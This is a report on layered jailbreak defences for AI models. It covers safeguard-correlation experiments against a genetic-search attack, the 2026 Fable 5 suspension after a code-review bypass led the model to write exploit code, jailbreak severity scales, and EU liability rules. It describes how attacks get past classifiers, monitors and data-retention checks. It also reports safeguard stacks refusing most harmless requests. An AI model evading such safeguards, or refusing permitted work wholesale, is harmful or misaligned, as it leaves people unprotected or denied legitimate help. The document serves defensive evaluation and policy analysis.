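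The grader, a language model, also affected the figures because it refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 answers, mostly ones where the attack had worked. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered the genetic search's success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for most defences, and from 74% to 66% with no defence. The rate against the guard model would have stayed at 3%, because the guard had blocked almost everything before grading, so its benefit would have looked smaller than it was. The researchers passed the 240 answers to a second grader from another developer, which classified 167 as harmful, and the table includes those verdicts.

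One of the two researchers also labelled 618 answers by hand, mostly ones where the automatic grader had abstained or given inconsistent verdicts. The researcher judged 494 of them harmful, while the automatic graders judged 402 harmful. The true success rates may therefore be a few points higher than the table shows, but errors of that size could not produce a fall from 74% to 3%.

### How much the safeguards overlapped

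Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared which of the 100 requests the genetic search got past each safeguard. For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, the correlation (φ) between these results ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, which looks like strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses.

The researchers then ran the same search three times with no safeguard and compared the runs. The average correlation (φ) was 0.62, and the three comparisons ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. No pair of safeguards was more strongly correlated than two runs without a safeguard could be. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request succeeded without a defence, 71% of the correlation between safeguards disappeared.

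The safeguards were not independent, since φ was about 0.6, far above zero. Most of the correlation arises because some harmful answers are easier to get from the model than others. The study gives no reason to think that any particular pair of safeguards fails together because of how the two work.

In that comparison, each safeguard faced prompts that the search had tailored to it. In a real system every layer faces the same prompt, so the researchers also tested all seven safeguards on one set of 800 attack prompts. The guard model blocked 786, the middle-layer probe 30 and the token-anomaly filter seven. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none, and the correlation φ between them was 1.00. Two safeguards that block nothing always fail together, so such a correlation is not evidence of how they work. Testers can recognise these cases by running the same prompts with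 no defence.

### What the complete stack achieved

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the genetic search against the full set of layers, called a stack. They also counted how many harmless requests the stack refused, out of 100 written to resemble the harmful ones.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 74% | 8% |
| Perturbation aggregator alone | 65% | 20% |
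| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 57% | 82% |
| Guard model alone | 3.0% | 26% |
| All seven safeguards | 2.3% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard model more than tripled the refusals of harmless requests. Attack success fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests, the guard model and the six safeguards together refused 398.

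Without the guard model, the six layers together did better than the best of them alone, but attacks still had a 57% success rate. The researchers would have predicted 47% if they had relied on separate tests of each layer and counted only the requests that got past all six. They also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and each pair did no better than its stronger safeguard alone.

Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated the false positives. The full stack refused 23 harmless requests that no safeguard had refused alone. Some layers change the prompt or the model's instructions, which changes what the other layers process.

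The researchers repeated the study on Llama-2-7b, which refuses more readily. All 300 attacks on the seven-layer stack failed, but the stack also refused all 500 harmless requests.

A deployer can use the joint-miss formula to decide whether to add a layer or replace one. If filter A misses 5% and filter B misses 60% of what A misses, adding B lowers the miss rate to 3%. Replacing A with a filter that misses 2% lowers it further and avoids B's false positives.

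The guard model's 19% shows the danger of relying on one layer, however good it looks. Adding the refusal-priming prompt might have covered the guard model's weakness, but the study did not test the two together, and the prompt alone caused refusals of 39% of the harmless requests. Both models were also small, and every attack was a single message, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a commercial service would perform. More encouragingly, Google found that a probe and a language-model classifier worked better together than either did alone.

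### Layers that work in different ways

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found a large difference between adding a similar layer and adding a different one. The tests used 560 AI agent actions that a safeguard should block, such as deleting a database. Some safeguards were language models acting as judges, and another was a list of 174 rules that looked for fixed patterns in the text of an action.

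| Pair | Miss rates alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| The rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

One judge missed 49% of what the other had missed, while the rules missed only about 12% of what the judge had missed. Although the rules were less accurate than either judge, adding them to a judge caught more of its misses than adding a second judge did.

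Yang also expresses the results as a number of equivalent layers:

n = ln P(both miss) ÷ ln g

Here g is the geometric mean of the two miss rates, √(ab). Two independent layers give n = 2. The two judges give about 1.3, and the rules with a judge give about 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that combined a DeepSeek judge with one from another company gave 1.31 to 1.43, and pairs from a single company gave 1.21 to 1.32.

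Improving one layer does not always improve the whole stack. Yang added rules about cloud services, which lowered the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting actions sent to a person for review as missed. But the larger rule set stopped no additional actions when combined with three judges, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards, so these figures do not measure resistance to attack. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one set, on topics they did not cover. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there were too few data to establish it.

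Shared origins may explain some of the overlap between judges' errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more often if they share a developer or an architecture or are similar in size. The errors of more accurate models were also more correlated. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs of shared errors between models from different companies, though in a small exploratory sample. Both papers tested general tasks, not safety. Still, a deployer that uses one language model to check another should not assume that models from different companies make different mistakes.

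### Preventing a harmful answer or limiting the damage

Refusal training, safety classifiers and probes all depend on recognising harm in a text. Other measures depend on who the user is, what else the user has sent, or how quickly staff respond. Anthropic relied on this difference when it defended Fable 5. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes monitoring as the way to detect and shut down whatever gets past the other safeguards.

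**Limits on access** prevent harmful answers because people without access cannot send requests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic describes an access programme for biology, and it had earlier restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. Rewording a prompt does not get around these limits, but they fail when an approved user is malicious or has their login details stolen.

**Monitoring across conversations** can detect attacks that look harmless one request at a time. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. Monitoring usually acts after the model has answered, but it can prevent a harmful answer if it stops the attacker while the attempts are still failing. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, stopping the attacker after 100 attempts instead of 1,000 cuts the chance of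 at least one success from 63% to 9.5%. Attackers can weaken this protection by spreading their attempts over unrelated accounts.

Monitoring over time depends on **data retention**, which blocks nothing by itself. Anthropic keeps requests to its most capable models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. Some business customers, especially in regulated industries, could not accept this. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announces a system that lets them store the data in their own cloud accounts while Anthropic's software checks it. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, which leaves Anthropic with much less to compare across requests. The announcement gives no detection rate, so customers cannot calculate how much protection the new system will add.

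OpenAI faces the same conflict. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the company's existing checks for customers whose data it does not retain judge each interaction separately. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI is testing a system that would look for patterns across related interactions and send the company a narrow safety signal.

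Account bans only limit the damage, because a banned user keeps the answers already received. They prevent further answers if the person cannot return. The AI Brief's *Our commitment to community safety*, a summary of an OpenAI post, says that OpenAI may disable an account, ban the same user's other accounts and try to stop the user from opening new ones.

**Human review** prevents harm only if the system holds an answer or action until someone has approved it. Otherwise it can only limit the damage. If reviewers read only what an automated monitor flags, they miss everything the monitor misses, so they are not a separate layer of defence. They then mainly confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Anthropic's new system sends its flags to the customer, whose own staff must act on them.

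Someone also has to be available to do the review. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a person. It missed 1.4% of the harmful actions if those referrals counted as caught, but 9.8% if nobody reviewed them.

**Bug bounties** pay or otherwise encourage outside researchers to report jailbreaks. By the time a researcher reports one, the model has already given the harmful response, so a bounty can only prevent later harm, and only if the developer fixes the weakness before attackers use it. Bounties also don't help with jailbreaks that their discoverers keep secret. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

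**Fast repair** limits how long a known jailbreak works, and follows Vassilev's advice to keep monitoring and updating. But if the repair is another classifier trained on similar examples, it may share the existing classifiers' weaknesses. A repair can also add false positives, as Anthropic's repair to Fable 5 did.

### Where extra layers stop helping

If any layer can block a request, the false positives add up. On the invented service with 10 million requests a day, two filters that each block 0.1% of harmless requests would together block close to 10,000 a day if they mostly block the same requests, and close to 20,000 if they rarely do. A filter that works differently from the others may catch attacks they miss, but it may also block harmless requests they allow.

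Developers can improve a layer so that it interrupts fewer legitimate questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic evidently considered most of the earlier interruptions unnecessary.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest model available. A deployer still has good reason to protect its own product, but the public gains little if another model gives attackers equally useful help with fewer safeguards. The public gains more when the protected model can do something dangerous that the others cannot.

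Open-weight models lose most of their layers of defence once someone downloads them. Filters, monitoring and account bans are part of the service around a model, so a person who runs their own copy can leave them out. Only the safeguards trained into the model remain, and further training can weaken those too. Testing an open-weight model behind a company's filters therefore gives no assurance about downloaded copies.

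### Before calling two defences independent

A deployer should run both defences on the same harmful requests, record each defence's result for each request, and check how often the second misses what the first missed. The test should include a run with no defence, so that neither defence is credited with stopping requests that would have failed anyway. It should also separate easy requests from hard ones.

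The precision of an estimate of how often filter B misses the requests that filter A missed depends on how many requests A missed, not how many the deployer sent. Suppose A misses 50 of 1,000 requests and B misses three of those 50, or 6%. That is close to the 5% expected if the filters failed independently, but with only 50 cases the true figure could be as high as about 17%. The two filters together might then miss more than 0.8% of requests, over three times the 0.25% found by multiplying their separate 5% miss rates.

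Next, the deployer should check whether the defences share a base model, training examples, a supplier, or a monitor that decides what the next layer examines. It should also confirm that every layer is switched on in the configuration it uses, since a contract with no data retention may remove the monitoring that tracks use over time. Skilled testers should then try more than one kind of adaptive attack on the assembled system, and the deployer should measure how many harmless requests the same system refuses.

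Many deployers cannot see a developer's individual layers, so they cannot do all of this. Without joint results, they should not multiply the published miss rates. Two filters that judge the same unaltered request cannot together miss more than the better one misses alone, so the lowest miss rate a deployer can safely claim for the pair is the better filter's rate, measured on similar attacks.

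## The US demand for a model that could not be jailbroken, and the severity scales that followed

In June 2026 the US government forced Claude Fable 5 off the market because of one reported jailbreak. The press reported that officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass. Fable 5 came back less than three weeks later with safeguards that Anthropic still described as breakable.

### Nineteen days offline

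On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 only to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards therefore had to keep that ability from the public. In the month before launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

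Researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to Gadget Review, the Commerce Department had never before used export rules to take a commercial AI model offline.

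On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### What the bypass produced

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program's source code and fix any flaws. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

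Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the exploit demonstration. The eight it named include Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small, cheap models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no ability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work.

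These are the company's own findings, and it had a strong commercial reason to show that the breach was minor. The exploit is also hard to describe as "routine defensive work". In early July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block. Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find is "low-risk dual use", which the classifiers often block, but only as part of the safety margin. Developing exploits is "high-risk dual use", which they should always block. By those categories, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fell within the safety margin, but the classifiers should have blocked the exploit. If eight other models could write the same code, though, the exploit would have given an attacker little extra help.

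The July list also shows why this policy is hard to enforce. Anthropic wants to stop its model from finding vulnerabilities that no other widely available model can find, while letting it find easier ones. But a request to check source code reads the same whether the flaw is trivial or extremely subtle. A classifier that examines the request can't distinguish the two cases, and one that examines the answer would have to estimate how hard the flaw was to find.

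### The case for the ban and the case against it

Officials were angry about Anthropic's conduct as well as the jailbreak. An executive order of 2 June had called for voluntary government oversight of AI models. According to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*, which summarises Axios reporting, officials accused Anthropic of ignoring the order by releasing Fable 5 before the government had set up the clearinghouse that could have approved it. One official also complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible.

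Gadget Review reports that the White House demanded zero jailbreaks. Citing the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, it also says officials concluded that users could bypass the guardrails to reach Mythos 5's cybersecurity abilities. Anthropic says that the directive gave no details of the security concern and that the government had shared its evidence only verbally. The demand for zero jailbreaks is therefore less certain than the ban, and The Decoder discusses it only as something the government might be insisting on.

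The ban is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to the vulnerabilities. The public and restricted versions used the same underlying model, and the government had a report of a working bypass by the third day after launch. Officials could not tell from one narrow bypass how much more work an attacker would need to reach the rest of the model's abilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2023 that a jailbreak "could be life or death" in some scientific fields.

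Anthropic replied that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had taken part in thousands of hours of testing, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak. The company suspected that no developer could currently achieve perfect jailbreak resistance, and it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new frontier models.

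Test results support that last argument. By December 2025 the UK institute had jailbroken every system it had tested, so a rule of zero jailbreaks would have excluded all of them. But the argument does not show that Fable 5 was safe enough, because a government could accept that every model has some jailbreaks and still set a stricter limit for a model with unusually dangerous abilities. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

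More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross asking for the controls to be lifted. The signatories included Alex Stamos and Katie Moussouris, both well known in computer security. According to The Decoder's summary, they argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely so, and named some of the same rival models as Anthropic did. This gives Anthropic's comparison some outside support, although the signatories were discussing the models' general ability, not the specific tasks in Amazon's report.

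They also warned that the controls deprived defenders of their best tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. The claim about defenders is hard to reconcile with their first point, because if other models find flaws just as well, defenders lose little when they lose access to one. Their point about timing is stronger, since export controls can delay attackers only briefly if anyone will soon be able to download a model of similar ability.

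### What ended the dispute

Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both versions are extraordinarily strong.

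If Anthropic is right that the technique produced nothing that weaker models couldn't produce, the repair prevented very little harm and gave programmers more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The repair was more valuable if the technique could have led to something worse, and that possibility justified the officials' caution.

Anthropic also made several commitments to the government:

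- For models that extend what AI can do in areas relevant to national security, government testers will get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them.
- Anthropic will notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response so that others can test them.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint security research.
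- It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared voluntary standard.

The US demand for a model that could not be jailbroken was not met. Even the known technique may still work in a small share of cases, although the answer might be useless. In the notice announcing Fable 5's return, Anthropic repeated that full robustness is probably impossible. The government still lifted the controls. It stopped requiring full robustness as a condition of the model's availability and accepted a repair, earlier testing and a promise to report problems.

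Those terms do not specify how serious a jailbreak would have to be to justify another ban, so a company could meet all of them and still have its model withdrawn over the next narrow finding. Anthropic acknowledged that governments had no agreed standard for when to act, and that developers had none for which reports to handle first. It proposed a severity scale to fill this gap.

### Grading jailbreaks by severity

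Software security already has such a scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10 so that organisations can decide which to repair first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes Anthropic's proposal as explicitly modelled on CVSS.

Anthropic is drafting its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The version it published in July has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

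In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure attempts to bypass models' cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the framework before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The article calls the two proposals strikingly similar but does not confirm that Anthropic helped to write the Forum's.

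The Forum's and Anthropic's severity scales use the same four dimensions. The Forum's scale scores each dimension from 0 to 3, while Anthropic's scores capability gain up to 4.

| Dimension | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: what the attacker gets beyond existing tools | 0 for nothing new; 4 for expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused | 0 for nothing new; 3 for roughly what the model could do with no safeguards |
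| Breadth: how many kinds of attack the technique helps with | 0 if it works on a single vulnerability; higher if it works on many targets or tasks | 0 for one fixed action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of use: how much effort turns the technique into an attack | Higher if the user needs less skill with language models | 0 if a skilled person must steer it; 3 if a novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
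| Ease of discovery | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret; full marks if it is public or almost obvious | 0 if finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special equipment; 3 if anyone can look it up |

On Anthropic's scale, the rater scores capability gain first. If that score is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise the rater adds the four scores and converts the total to a level, which the rater may then raise but not lower. Anthropic's examples of reasons to raise it are that the jailbreak has produced something severe in its own right, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, that nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, or that the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another known weakness.

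The quality of the answers counts towards capability gain. If a technique produces a hundred supposed vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker needs expertise to identify those five, so the score is lower. The skill needed to write the prompts counts separately, under ease of use, so a jailbreak can be very hard to operate and still score highly for capability gain.

In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives two of Anthropic's worked examples. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, a common attack on databases, is CJS-0 if the material already appears in ordinary tutorials.

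The Forum groups its dimensions into severity and likelihood and adds the scores to get a final rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware, capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, so an easy and widely known technique cannot get a serious rating if it offers attackers nothing new. The Forum says companies should handle a jailbreak that scores 0 through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings, and stresses that it may still be harmful.

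A severity level is useful only if it leads to action. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary countermeasures against the most severe class of jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed the severity. This class includes jailbreaks that attackers are using to cause a devastating failure of power grids or banking systems. The company's notice sets no response time for less severe findings.

### The Amazon finding on both scales

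The Amazon technique, which took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, would get the lowest possible rating on both scales if Anthropic's comparison with other models is correct. Its capability gain would be 0, which ends scoring at CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale and caps its rating at the lowest level on the Forum's.

The technique would probably have scored higher on the other dimensions. It revealed several vulnerabilities, so its breadth on Anthropic's scale would be above 0. Its breadth on the Forum's scale is harder to guess, because the description of the technique covers only one codebase and it may not work on others. Its ease of use seems high on either scale, since asking a model to fix flaws takes little skill.

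The discoverability score is ambiguous under Anthropic's rules. A technique this simple might count as almost obvious, which earns the maximum. But it might also score 0, because Amazon is a Glasswing partner and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Secrecy makes a jailbreak less urgent while it lasts, but it doesn't stop an attacker from finding the same technique independently.

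The other three dimensions count only if capability gain is above 0. Suppose they add up to five points. The finding is then CJS-0 if capability gain is 0, but its total is 6 if capability gain is 1. A small disagreement about what other models can do might therefore move a finding up by more than one level.

Anthropic and the officials disagreed about this in June. The officials reportedly believed that the bypass could expose Mythos 5's abilities, while Anthropic believed it exposed nothing that less capable models couldn't do. Giving the same tasks to other models and comparing the results could have settled the disagreement. A shared scale would not have settled it alone, but it would have made clear that this was the test to run.

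### Who rates the jailbreak, and against what

Anthropic ran that experiment itself in June, wrote the draft scale, and reviews the Fable 5 jailbreaks that outside researchers submit. The rule that a level can only be raised offers limited protection, because it applies after somebody has chosen the four scores, and a developer that wants a low rating can give capability gain a low score. Outsiders can repeat the comparison if they have the original prompts and results. They would find it harder to check a top score on the Forum's scale, because that score requires a comparison with a version of the model that has no safeguards, which usually only the developer has.

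Government testers with early access could make both comparisons, so Anthropic's commitment to CAISI and other agencies is more valuable than the scale alone. A company or government that has already taken a public position is not a neutral judge. It would help if two parties scored the same finding separately and published all four numbers.

Another problem is that the same model behaviour can be rated differently as the baseline moves. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before then would have rated highly, but one that leads a model to find it today is CJS-0 because every scanner detects it.

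Rating a jailbreak as less severe when attackers can get the same help elsewhere makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to repair first, since blocking that help protects few people. But it works badly as a measure of total danger. As models improve, and especially as people download open-weight models that nobody can recall, more harmful help will count as "already available". Ratings could then fall every year while attacks increase, and a jailbreak rated CJS-0 in 2028 could provide help that would have been rated critical in 2026.

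The baseline could also let companies excuse one another. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and a jailbreak of either one produces the same attack code. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks have a capability gain of 0 and neither company has a reason to act. Comparing a jailbreak only with what other models do without one would fix this. Anthropic's June comparison met that standard for the vulnerabilities, since the company said other public models found them without a bypass.

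A low breadth score can also understate a jailbreak's danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous in high-risk fields, and report that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in their attacks. An attacker who needs help with only one step does not need a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's rater can raise the level in such a case but does not have to.

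### Harms outside the scales

Both scales cover only cyber misuse. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers also leave out fraud and scams that involve no malware, although separate classifiers may block some of those. Developers would have to change more than the examples to use the same four dimensions for other harms.

Capability gain is still the right measure for biological and chemical weapons, but Anthropic's cyber scale gives its highest score to jailbreaks that help experts. Its researchers built the first Constitutional Classifiers mainly with novices in mind. A jailbreak that taught a beginner what every specialist knows could score low on the cyber scale and still be the kind of failure those classifiers are meant to prevent.

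Comparing a model with existing tools does not show how serious some harms are. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to act, or writes sexual material about a real person, the capability gain would be zero if another chatbot would have done the same, but the victim would be harmed just as much. In such cases a developer needs to know who is harmed, how badly and how often, and the cyber scales measure none of these.

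The AI security firm 0DIN has a scoring system with wider coverage, including illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright violations (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Each part scores the amount of prohibited content a model produces on a scale from 0 to 100, and these scores feed into an overall rating from 0 to 10. Scoring content avoids the moving baseline, because the amount of prohibited content in an answer stays the same when other models improve. But the score would not by itself distinguish a recipe printed in textbooks from one that only this model could supply.

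All three systems grade a technique or the content it produces, so none of them measures how often a product fails. A model with one critical jailbreak that nobody uses may cause less harm than a model with a hundred minor ones in daily use. A deployer comparing products would need both the severity of the known jailbreaks and the residual failure rate, because a low severity rating is not evidence of a low failure rate.

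## What developers and deployers owe the people who rely on a defence

A severity rating helps a developer decide which jailbreak to fix first. It does not determine what safeguards the developer should already have had, or who is responsible when those safeguards fail and someone is hurt. Engineers and lawmakers faced both questions with dangerous machines long before chatbots existed.

### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

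Engineers who design dangerous machines take three steps in a fixed order. First, they remove a hazard if they can, for example by choosing a process that needs no blade. If the machine needs a blade, they put a guard over it. Last, they warn the operator about the danger that remains. European machinery law has long required this order, and Article 9 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies it to the AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

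For a chatbot, removing the hazard could mean leaving dangerous material out of the training data or not connecting the model to tools it doesn't need. For example, a bank's customer chatbot doesn't need to run code. Refusal training, safety classifiers and monitoring are guards, while a notice that the chatbot may produce harmful content is a warning.

Warnings come last because they depend most on the person at risk, who has to read, understand and be able to act on them. They also don't protect people who never use the product, such as the victim of a poisoning that a chatbot helped someone plan.

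US law takes a similar approach. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), the American Law Institute's influential summary of court decisions, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A warning is not a substitute for a safer design that the maker could reasonably have adopted.

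Suppose a homework app gives children 20 harmful answers a month. An extra filter would stop 15 of them, but it would cost $1,000 a month and cause 50 needless refusals among a million answers. A warning alone would stop none of them. The company should add the filter and warn users about the remaining five. If the filter also refused half of all homework questions, the company might reasonably leave it out. Because no useful defence can stop every harmful answer, the company may be excused for the last five, but not for the 15 it could have prevented cheaply.

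### Which chatbots the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended use. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, along with AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A chatbot that ranks job applicants is therefore normally high-risk.

A general assistant, a shop's customer-service bot or a companion app normally isn't classed as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, even if its conversations can become dangerous. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* says that chatbot providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Providers can meet that duty without disclosing how often their safeguards fail.

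The makers of the underlying models have separate duties, whatever the chatbot is for. They must give companies that build on a general-purpose model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. If the EU classes a model as a systemic risk because it is so capable, its maker must also run adversarial tests, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and added new bans. The main dates are now as follows.

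| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model makers | 2 August 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

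### What a high-risk provider must disclose and a deployer must do

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider, the Act's term for the company that puts the system on the market, must make it resistant to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to change what it does. That wording clearly fits an attack by an outsider, but it fits a jailbreak by an authorised user less well.

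Article 13 covers that case better, because it deals with misuse as well as attacks. The provider's instructions must state the levels of accuracy and robustness established in testing, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could lower them. They must also describe how the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, both in its intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Jailbreaks have been published for years, so a provider could hardly argue that one was unforeseeable. If a recruitment chatbot resisted manipulation in English but often failed to in Polish, the provider would probably have to disclose the difference.

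Under Article 26, the deployer must follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee the system. It must monitor the system in use and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. These duties rest on the assumption that some failures will occur after launch. Deployers also depend on the provider's disclosures to know which weaknesses to watch for.

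A deployer can take on the provider's duties by using an ordinary chatbot for a high-risk purpose, such as screening job applicants. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then cooperate with the deployer, including by describing known limitations and failure modes and giving it technical access for testing. But the original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A deployer that ignores such a term could end up with all the provider's duties and no right to the information it needs to carry them out.

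### A legal standard for safeguards that people try to bypass

The Omnibus bans on sexual material come closer than the rest of the AI Act to setting a standard for jailbreak defences. They apply to systems built to make such material. They also apply to any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it without significant technical modification, if the provider has not put in place "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light.

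An explanatory recital to the Omnibus lists refusal training, filters and abuse detection among the possible safeguards. These safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The provider must account for foreseeable circumvention and respond when users get round the safeguards.

This standard does not require a failure rate of zero. A provider could comply even if someone occasionally obtained a forbidden image, provided its safeguards were good enough and it acted on reports, but not if it left out a standard filter and relied on a line in its terms of use. The standard's weak point is the phrase "sufficiently reduce", which neither the article nor the recital quantifies.

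### Compensation for harm under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mostly concerns companies and regulators, but a person who suffers harm can seek compensation under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 and counts software as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, a chart by Pliauskaite (2024) for the privacy association IAPP, confirms that this includes AI systems and software that people use online.

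Claimants have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some loss of property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money lost because a chatbot quoted the wrong price.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its presentation, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of its intended users. According to the recitals published by the Council of the European Union, foreseeable use includes some kinds of misuse, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. Under the same recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company cannot avoid liability by listing every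 conceivable side effect.

One provision could matter to companies that sell jailbreak defences as separate products. If a product's "very purpose" is to prevent damage, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give a smoke alarm as an example. A safety filter seems to fit this description, although a court would have to decide.

One missed request does not by itself make a filter defective, since the failure is only one of several circumstances to consider. The seller could argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect filter when no company can make one. The injured person could reply that the public does not read research on jailbreaks, and that the seller's advertising created the expectation. An accurate description of the filter's limits would therefore help the seller, but it would not be enough if comparable filters routinely caught what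 this one missed.

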